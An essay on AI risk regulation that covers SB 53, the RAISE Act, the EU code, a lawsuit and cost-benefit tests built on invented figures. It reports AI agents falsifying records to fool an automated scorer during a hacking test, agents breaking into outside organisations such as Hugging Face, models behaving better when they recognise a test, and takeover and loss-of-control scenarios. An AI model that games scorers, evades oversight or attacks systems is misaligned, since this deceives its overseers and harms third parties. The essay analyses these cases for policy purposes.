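The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are research aims: recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. No court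 had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported the next day.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents that include the attack on Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, then turns to bioweapons, extinction and runaway self-improvement. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the press release for the suit, leads with bioweapons and cyberattacks. The complaint's order makes sense for lawyers, because they can show a judge evidence of a break-in but can only forecast extinction.

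| Appeal | Main harms named | Request | Role of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Treat it as a global priority | None stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom, extinction | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | Makes the ban urgent |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI progress that nobody can understand or control | Tools for slowing down | Central |
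| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | The death of everyone | An end to reckless racing | Central to his deadline |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Five kinds of rule | Central to two of the five |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Loss of human control over the future | Shared capability limits | Matters less than how far AI surpasses people |
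| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | Hacking, bioweapons, loss of control, extinction | A court order to stop development | Central to the claim about self-improvement |

Several of these appeals rest on rapid human replacement in the sense that AI could quickly become able to push people out of power. Most do not rest on people losing their work, and only the October 2025 statement gives lost work a prominent place. Evidence that AI cannot automate its own research would seriously damage Coxon's argument, while showing that office workers would keep their jobs for thirty years would barely affect it.

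### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have to define what they are trying to prevent much more precisely than campaigners do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law specifically about frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

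The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

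- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control appears beside weapons and cyberattacks in a law already in force, but the law does not require anything like a takeover. If an agent escaped its developer's control and cut the power to a hospital, serious injuries to 51 patients could be enough to meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

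Mass unemployment would not qualify, even if AI lawfully took over every office job in California, because no model would have built a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. Gradual disempowerment would not qualify either, because it doesn't arise from a single incident.

The definition also includes a version of marginal risk. It excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes today's chatbots. The baseline is therefore a world without foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

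The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If 100,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, they would reach that number in about 29 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any risks from models they use internally.

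Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow that term is. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The clause most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That clause doesn't apply to tests designed to produce such behaviour.

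OpenAI's agents falsified records, but almost always to fool an automatic scorer during a hacking test. Lawyers could argue over whether this counts as deceiving the developer and over what the test was designed to produce. The year's clearest warning may therefore fall outside the law's reporting rule, even though loss of control is one of the law's stated concerns.

### New York and Brussels

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had different thresholds. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls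 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The final law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The new definition roughly halved the number of casualties required for a risk to count as catastrophic and added a model's evading control as its own route to catastrophe. The earlier bill covered weapons and crimes that a model commits on its own, but did not list evading control as a separate item.

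The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale and has a large effect on the European market or on things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

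A code of practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The code covers the takeover argument in more detail than either American law does. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible sources of lost control. It also calls for developers to consider risks to society beyond the four it names. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also bind developers that don't sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026.

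European officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations over the summer. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents, according to reporting summarised by Bot Mutiny.

### What most state laws are about

AI laws on catastrophic risk, like New York's RAISE Act, are unusual. Most state AI laws deal with matters such as bias, discrimination and consumer decisions, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them. It sorts the harms that policymakers might address into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm.

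Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law on AI discrimination. It requires companies that develop high-risk systems to take reasonable care that their software does not discriminate against consumers, which includes managing risks and assessing the systems' impact. The harm it is meant to prevent can happen to a single person, such as a job applicant rejected by biased software. As of March 2026 the law had not taken effect, because legislators had postponed it until at least June. Illinois passed a narrower law on discrimination in hiring, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's.

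Legislatures have passed many more laws on deepfakes. Nearly every state prohibits sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them. More than half of states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. These election laws are more vulnerable in court, and federal judges have blocked laws in California and Hawaii because the laws could suppress constitutionally protected parody and satire.

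Legislators have paid much less attention to economic harm. Tennessee gave performers rights over AI imitations of their voices, but Curl and Rozenshtein thought broader legislation on automation unlikely in the near future, since many states had only recently asked advisory groups to study it. Polls commonly find that people worry about jobs, but few statutes address that worry, probably because protecting careers by law is much harder than banning fake nudes.

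| Law or code | Harm that matters | Does it name loss of control? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number | Yes | Voluntary; the Act behind it binds developers |
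| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination against a consumer | No | Postponed until at least June 2026, as of March |
| State laws on sexual deepfakes | Sexual images of a person made without consent | No | Enacted in nearly all states |
| State laws on election deepfakes | Deceptive campaign material | No | Enacted in over half of states; judges blocked two |

The number of laws is a poor guide to their importance. Dozens of states can pass similar bans on deepfakes, while one California law covers most of the companies that build frontier models. But the count is evidence against the sweeping charge that all AI regulation depends on belief in takeover. Legislators would have no reason to repeal the laws on deepfakes or hiring if everybody stopped believing in it.

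The federal government could still override some state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge those that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But the order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

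AI legislation in Washington had largely stalled by 30 November 2026, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want an AI bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public has let the AI industry choose the subject of debate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions other people can't understand. On this view, a warning also works as an advertisement, because only a genius could build something so dangerous. Ball objects more to how the industry frames the debate than to any particular probability of extinction.

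Critics on the right suspect a more practical motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise raises the question of who stands to gain most from his rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

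Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million pays 20%. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be less than 4%. A law requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would be much more open to this criticism.

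Safety and profit probably overlap most clearly in Anthropic's position on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open models. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei then called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to developers with weaker safeguards. It also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply, so Anthropic would want to stop it even if its models were harmless.

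An agreement to slow down could also suit the companies, since rivals that all promise to improve their products more slowly can save money without losing customers to one another. In a federal lawsuit filed in September, four subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). The companies also face plaintiffs who say they are going too fast.

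### What a motive can and cannot show

Warnings about AI are older than the companies accused of inventing them, and Ball himself acknowledges that they are not new. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

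This reply works better for Good than for Altman, since a person can sincerely hold an old fear and still find it useful for business. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped found OpenAI. The nonprofits' complaint quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that meanwhile "there will be great companies created".

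Some people who give these warnings have little obvious reason to promote an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Coxon gave up his job, and two other researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join METR. Public Citizen has criticised large corporations for decades. This point applies less to "Pacing the Frontier", because all its signers worked for AI companies and many presumably owned shares in them.

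Plaintiffs are also using AI executives' warnings as evidence against their companies. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to show that the companies knew about the danger. They also cite the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Securities law gives companies reasons to disclose such risks, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere. But an executive who talks about extinction only to attract customers now gives evidence to people who want a court to stop the product's development.

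Amodei's stated strategy makes his motives hard for outsiders to judge. He wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and he says this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He might therefore behave much the same whether he seeks commercial success for the sake of safety or uses safety as an excuse for seeking it.

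An independent check is the way to find out whether a claim is true, whatever the motive behind it. Motive matters more when nobody else can check. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's assessment is therefore a better reason for doubt than the fact that Anthropic sells AI.

### The argument on the left

People on the left who distrust AI companies disagree about whether to believe the companies' warnings. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to news coverage that treats the people who build AI as the experts on its dangers. On this view, a left-wing campaign against extinction risk would accept the industry's flattering picture of its own products.

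David Futrelle takes the opposite view in *The Nation*. He compares the summer's break-ins to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, who wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure was an impression rather than a measurement, and OpenAI stopped the agents. But Futrelle's conclusion that governments should regulate aggressively doesn't depend on her percentage being right.

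In January 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tried to reconcile the two sides in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He argued that people who fear extinction and people who fight present injustice have a common opponent in companies that put profit first. A company that cuts corners to keep up with competitors can produce a biased product this year and an uncontrollable one later.

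This seems more convincing than treating every warning as marketing. The left has long argued that companies endanger the public when safety conflicts with profit, and it would be odd to make an exception for AI because the companies admit the danger. Lovely's alliance would still be hard to hold together. A group that wants SB 53 to cover discrimination and lost work and one that wants to ban superintelligence may agree about the companies but still compete for legislators' time.

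## Which policies still make sense if the takeover scenario is wrong

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said in an interview with the former White House adviser Dean Ball that people seemed to disagree most about whether a catastrophic rogue AI was plausible, and that this was a major cause of their other disagreements. People on both sides often have to vote on the same bill. They are unlikely to settle the question before the vote, but they can work out whether the case for that bill depends on the answer.

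### Putting numbers on a policy

The test is to remove the takeover scenario and ask whether the policy's remaining benefits exceed its costs. As a formula:

Adopt the policy if the sum of *p* × *s* × *H* over all scenarios is greater than *C*.

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario if nobody adopts the policy, *s* is the share of the harm that the policy would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the policy's cost, including any harm the policy itself causes. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting biased software can mean going back to human decision-makers, who are also biased. Removing the takeover scenario means setting its *p* to zero.

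The two policies compared here are hypothetical, and their numbers are invented. The first is an audit rule that requires frontier developers to admit outside inspectors for ten years, at a cost of $10 billion. The second is a five-year worldwide halt to frontier training, which costs $10 trillion, mostly because it delays medicines and economic growth.

| Scenario (invented numbers) | Probability in ten years | Harm | Share audits prevent | Expected saving from audits | Share halt prevents | Expected saving from halt |
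|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | $5 trillion | 2% | $10 billion | 30% | $150 billion |
| Accident | 50% | $0.5 trillion | 5% | $12.5 billion | 20% | $50 billion |
| Structural harm | 20% | $10 trillion | 0.1% | $2 billion | 20% | $400 billion |
| Total without takeover | | | | $24.5 billion | | $600 billion |
| Cost | | | | $10 billion | | $10,000 billion |

If the takeover scenario is wrong, the audit rule is still worth its cost, even if audits work only half as well as assumed. The halt would prevent much more harm than the audit rule, but it would cost about 17 times as much as it saves.

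If takeover would do $1,000 trillion of damage, roughly nine years of world output, and the halt would prevent half of that on average, then each percentage point of takeover probability adds 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 trillion = $5 trillion to the halt's benefits. Without takeover, those benefits fall $9.4 trillion short of the halt's cost, so the halt becomes worthwhile once the probability of takeover exceeds about 1.9%.

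That threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the invented example | Takeover probability at which the halt becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| Secret training elsewhere means the halt prevents only a tenth of the harm | 9.4% |
| The halt also forgoes AI that would have made another catastrophe of the same size one percentage point less likely | 3.9% |
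| Takeover kills all eight billion people, at $10 million a death | 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,300 |
| The halt makes takeover more likely | None |

The third row reflects an argument by Winter and Bullock (2026) in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They note that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so it is inconsistent to treat its risks as limitless but its benefits as modest. They also expect authoritarian states to continue AI research if democracies restrict it, so restrictions could make takeover more likely, as in the last row. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* also argues that heavy regulation could backfire in several ways. If it did, a greater fear of takeover would be a reason to oppose the halt.

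The extinction row raises a different problem. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel warns against this kind of reasoning. His warning is fair if someone defends a halt by multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance of takeover at 5%, since people buy fire insurance against smaller risks than that. But experts disagree about the 5% figure, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell who is right.

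### Seven policies without takeover

The same test gives rough answers for seven policies that governments have adopted or are considering. These answers are judgements, because nobody has reliable figures for most of the benefits.

| Policy | Benefit without takeover | Main cost or harm | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audits | Reveal unsafe tests and false safety claims | Paperwork; leaks of trade secrets | Yes |
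| Government power to block a release | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Political abuse; late products | Probably, with a time limit and a right of appeal |
| Delay before a model helps build its successor | Catches faults before the successor inherits them | Slower research | Doubtful |
| Limits on open-weight models | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities | Less outside research; more concentrated power | A short delay might; a ban probably not |
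| DNA-synthesis screening | Keeps materials from attackers | Checks on honest laboratories | Yes, even without AI |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for accidents | Lawsuits; excessive caution | Yes |
| Competition law | Limits concentrated power | Can add to the pressure to cut corners | Yes, and more easily than with takeover |

Transparency rules and audits place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden that would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Audits require more work because inspectors need access to a company's staff and computers, but they let inspectors check whether the company follows its own safety plan.

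Such rules have to cover work inside the laboratory. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, not in commercial use. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered them. Employees can also reveal what inspectors overlook, but California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job involves catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has less protection.

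The case for letting a government block a model's release rests largely on Derek Thompson's point about hacking, which doesn't depend on the takeover scenario. In April 2026, when Anthropic had a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws, Winter and Bullock judged that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law.

Delaying a model's use in building its successor is harder to justify if the takeover scenario is wrong, because hospitals and software makers can't use the delay and so gain little protection from it. The delay could still help inspectors find a secret loyalty before the model passed it on, but they could look for one during training without stopping the research. If takeover is a real possibility, the delay is far more valuable because it may be the last chance to correct a model before it shapes a more capable one.

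Whether limits on open-weight models still make sense depends on which other policies are already in place. In the earlier invented example of biological attacks, checks by suppliers cut the expected number of attacks from 2 to 0.5. If limits on open-weight models would halve whatever number remained, they would prevent one attack without the checks but only a quarter of an attack with them, at the same cost. A government should therefore start with supplier checks such as DNA-synthesis screening.

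Holding AI companies liable for harm still makes sense if the takeover scenario is wrong, because companies cause accidents at any level of AI capability. Winter and Bullock doubt that existing law makes AI companies careful enough and want legislatures to start reforming it soon.

The case for competition law, unusually, gets stronger if the takeover scenario is wrong. Someone who fears takeover above all might accept a monopoly if it moved more slowly, because rivalry could make laboratories careless. That risk matters less to someone who doesn't expect takeover.

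### When one remedy makes another danger worse

Nonproliferation has the opposite effect to competition law, since it can reduce misuse while concentrating power. Suppose a government restricts a dangerous model to one company and one ministry, which prevents $150 billion of expected harm from misuse. If the restriction also raises the chance of a successful coup from 1% to 3%, and a coup would do $10 trillion of harm, it adds $200 billion of expected harm. The policy then does more harm than good, even though it works as planned against terrorists.

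Giving the courts and the legislature their own access to the model might help. If that limited the increase in the chance of a coup to one percentage point, the added danger would cost $100 billion and the restriction would be worthwhile again. But more people would then have access to a dangerous model, and one of them might leak it. Curl and Rozenshtein list concentration of power among the things lawmakers should weigh, and warn that decentralising AI can make rules harder to enforce.

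Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the dispute between the American Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to force a company to change a model or cut it out of military supply chains. Their alternative resembles the proposal for military AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but it covers every system a government uses, and someone would still have to decide which orders were illegal.

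### What the two camps endorsed together

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, published a joint statement in Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft of the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. At a workshop that July, Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

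The statement supports several policies:

- Frontier developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who can follow and evaluate AI.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
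- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

Both sides also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and prepare controls that work even if training has failed to give it the right aims. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later showed why these precautions are needed. Both sides generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use it.

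This agreement is better evidence that transparency and audits pass the test than the invented numbers are. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the explosive progress in *AI 2027*, but they endorse these measures. The statement leaves the hardest questions open, though. It doesn't support a halt, limits on open-weight models or a power to block releases. It also doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails an audit, so both sides might support the same audits and still disagree about how to act on the results.

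Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about "strong AGI", which both groups define as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company can't build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because development would need slow feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years.

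Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think getting an AI system's aims right is vital to keeping it safe, because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls.

Automated AI research could help show who is right. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. One reader of the statement asked what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of the research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. By Amdahl's law, even if the automated 70% took no time, the research would go about 3.3 times as fast, which is a large change but far less than the fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027*.

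Agreement has not yet led to much federal law. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is too weak to fill in the formula, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The strictest version of the precautionary principle bans a technology until its developer proves that it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would stop every revolutionary technology, since all of them carry risks. They also don't accept the opposite rule, that companies may do anything until somebody proves it harmful. Almost nobody would apply that rule to private citizens buying nuclear weapons, for example.

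Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sliding scale. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has happened or that evidence has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

A policy with more marks needs a stronger case. An emergency order halting all frontier training to prevent misuse would have all three. An audit law passed after the summer's break-ins might have none, because the harm had already happened and the companies had already trained the models and run the tests.

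Normal lawmaking can also narrow a bad proposal. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version that eventually became law covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime.

The second mark works well for misuse, where the attacker is to blame, but poorly for misalignment. If a company trains a system that escapes and does damage, the company shares the blame. The first mark has a more serious problem, since a takeover would allow no second try. Kapoor and Narayanan allow precaution when the case for it is strong enough, but they don't specify how strong it must be.

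*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments neglect risks that are hard to study when they demand too much evidence before acting. It notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence themselves, so a company could resist disclosure because nobody had shown its models to be dangerous, even if disclosure was the only way to find out. The paper therefore recommends that the first rules help people identify and study risks.

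One objection is that tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the warnings proved right, while premature rules are less well remembered. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the spread of personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The engineer who writes as prof serious adds in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that rules about speculative harms can protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risk. He would rather invest in detecting harm and responding quickly.

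Casper and colleagues and prof serious disagree less than it seems about the first set of rules, since both want governments to collect more evidence. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) also supports this, and calls for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. A duty to report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so it should need little proof, while a ban should need much more. The main disagreement is over irreversible harms, because prof serious's plan to respond quickly assumes that somebody will still be able to respond.

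### Preparing before deciding

Winter and Bullock call their approach radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on preparing to regulate well later. They would hire AI experts, test models, help companies protect their models from theft, and write rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. Agencies could update definitions without a new law. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain's funding is far too little.

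Winter and Bullock's proposal rests on a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for good or ill, and doesn't depend on the takeover scenario. They accept that if progress stalls, most of the preparation will be redundant. They argue for starting anyway because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will be too late.

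The proposal that governments spend almost unlimited amounts goes too far. It rests on the view that even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the money. To break even, an agency that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of helping must save at least $20 billion if it does help. That is plausible for one good agency, but the tenth will probably add much less than the first, so the case for funding one agency doesn't justify almost unlimited spending.

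A deeper objection is that information is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose a regulator must release or block a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does $100 billion of damage, and blocking a safe one forgoes $5 billion of benefits. Without a test, releasing the model costs $10 billion on average and blocking it costs $4.5 billion, so she blocks it. A perfect test would save the $4.5 billion, because she could release every safe model and block every dangerous one. A test that missed half the dangerous models would be worth nothing, because releasing the models that passed would cost $5 billion on average, which is more than the cost of blocking everything.

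In practice, tests miss a lot. Anthropic's tests did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 was, and models that recognise a test may behave better during it. A government that wants more options should therefore pay for better tests as well as more testers.

The government also has to be willing to act on the results. Winter and Bullock worry about the opposite problem, that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that reporting rules and model tests are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. This is convincing for the powers they propose, but those powers can't stop a dangerous training run. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may eventually not be enough. If the fast takeover scenario is right, that point could pass while a legislature is still debating, so the rules with triggers may be the most important part of the plan.

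### Too much regulation or too little

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson warns that enforcing a limit on powerful AI would require ever-wider controls, with no obvious end. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. If the cost of building a model with a given ability fell as fast, a $1 billion model today would cost $1 million in three years. Regulators who wanted to keep that ability rare would soon have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a few. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, they might end up supervising most computing, which would require something close to a world government.

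Hanson also objects to calling such limits a "pause", because he sees little reason to expect dramatic gains in people's ability to control AI. A pause would withhold the concrete systems he thinks people need to learn from.

Hanson's argument about scope is strong against a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability, but weaker against audits of the leading developers, who remain few even as everybody else gets better models. He replies that if rules greatly slowed the leaders, more organisations would catch up and become subject to those rules. That applies to a halt, but ordinary audits wouldn't slow the leaders much.

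Rules can also cover too little. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within a few months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The bill would not have covered such a model until legislators changed the cost threshold.

Answering Hanson's point about learning, one of his readers expects nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid by taking more time over ideas they already have. Anthropic's decision to leave some of its training exercises out of Mythos 5, which it now regrets, looks like such a mistake. Hanson himself says regulation works best when it addresses concrete examples of things going wrong. After the summer of 2026, rules for testing AI agents meet that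 standard, although a ban on superintelligence still doesn't.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, thinks too little regulation is a greater danger than too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison. Clumsy rules also worry her little, because they usually slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak summarises Grace's earlier reply to people who doubt that officials understand AI well enough to regulate it, which was that officials don't need discernment to obstruct AI.

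The halt example shows that Grace's comparison depends on the assumed risk of takeover. If takeover is impossible, the halt wastes $9.4 trillion, which is not a minuscule amount. If takeover has a 5% chance of killing everyone, each death counts as $10 million and the halt prevents half the harm, then failing to halt costs about $2,000 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Grace is right about the asymmetry for anyone who accepts those assumptions, but she can't use it to persuade someone who rejects them. The asymmetry also disappears if clumsy regulation makes takeover more likely.

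Overregulation can also kill people. Winter and Bullock believe that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned coal and other dirty fuels instead. A halt to AI development that delayed a cancer treatment by five years would also cause deaths, although nobody could identify the victims.

Grace doubts that a halt would last extremely long. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a man on fire who won't let her put him out in case he never gets warm again. The history of nuclear power suggests that restarting can still take decades. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand were also to blame.

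A halt that expired unless legislators renewed it would limit this danger somewhat, but not reliably. In 2001 Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire after four years, then kept renewing some of them until 2020.
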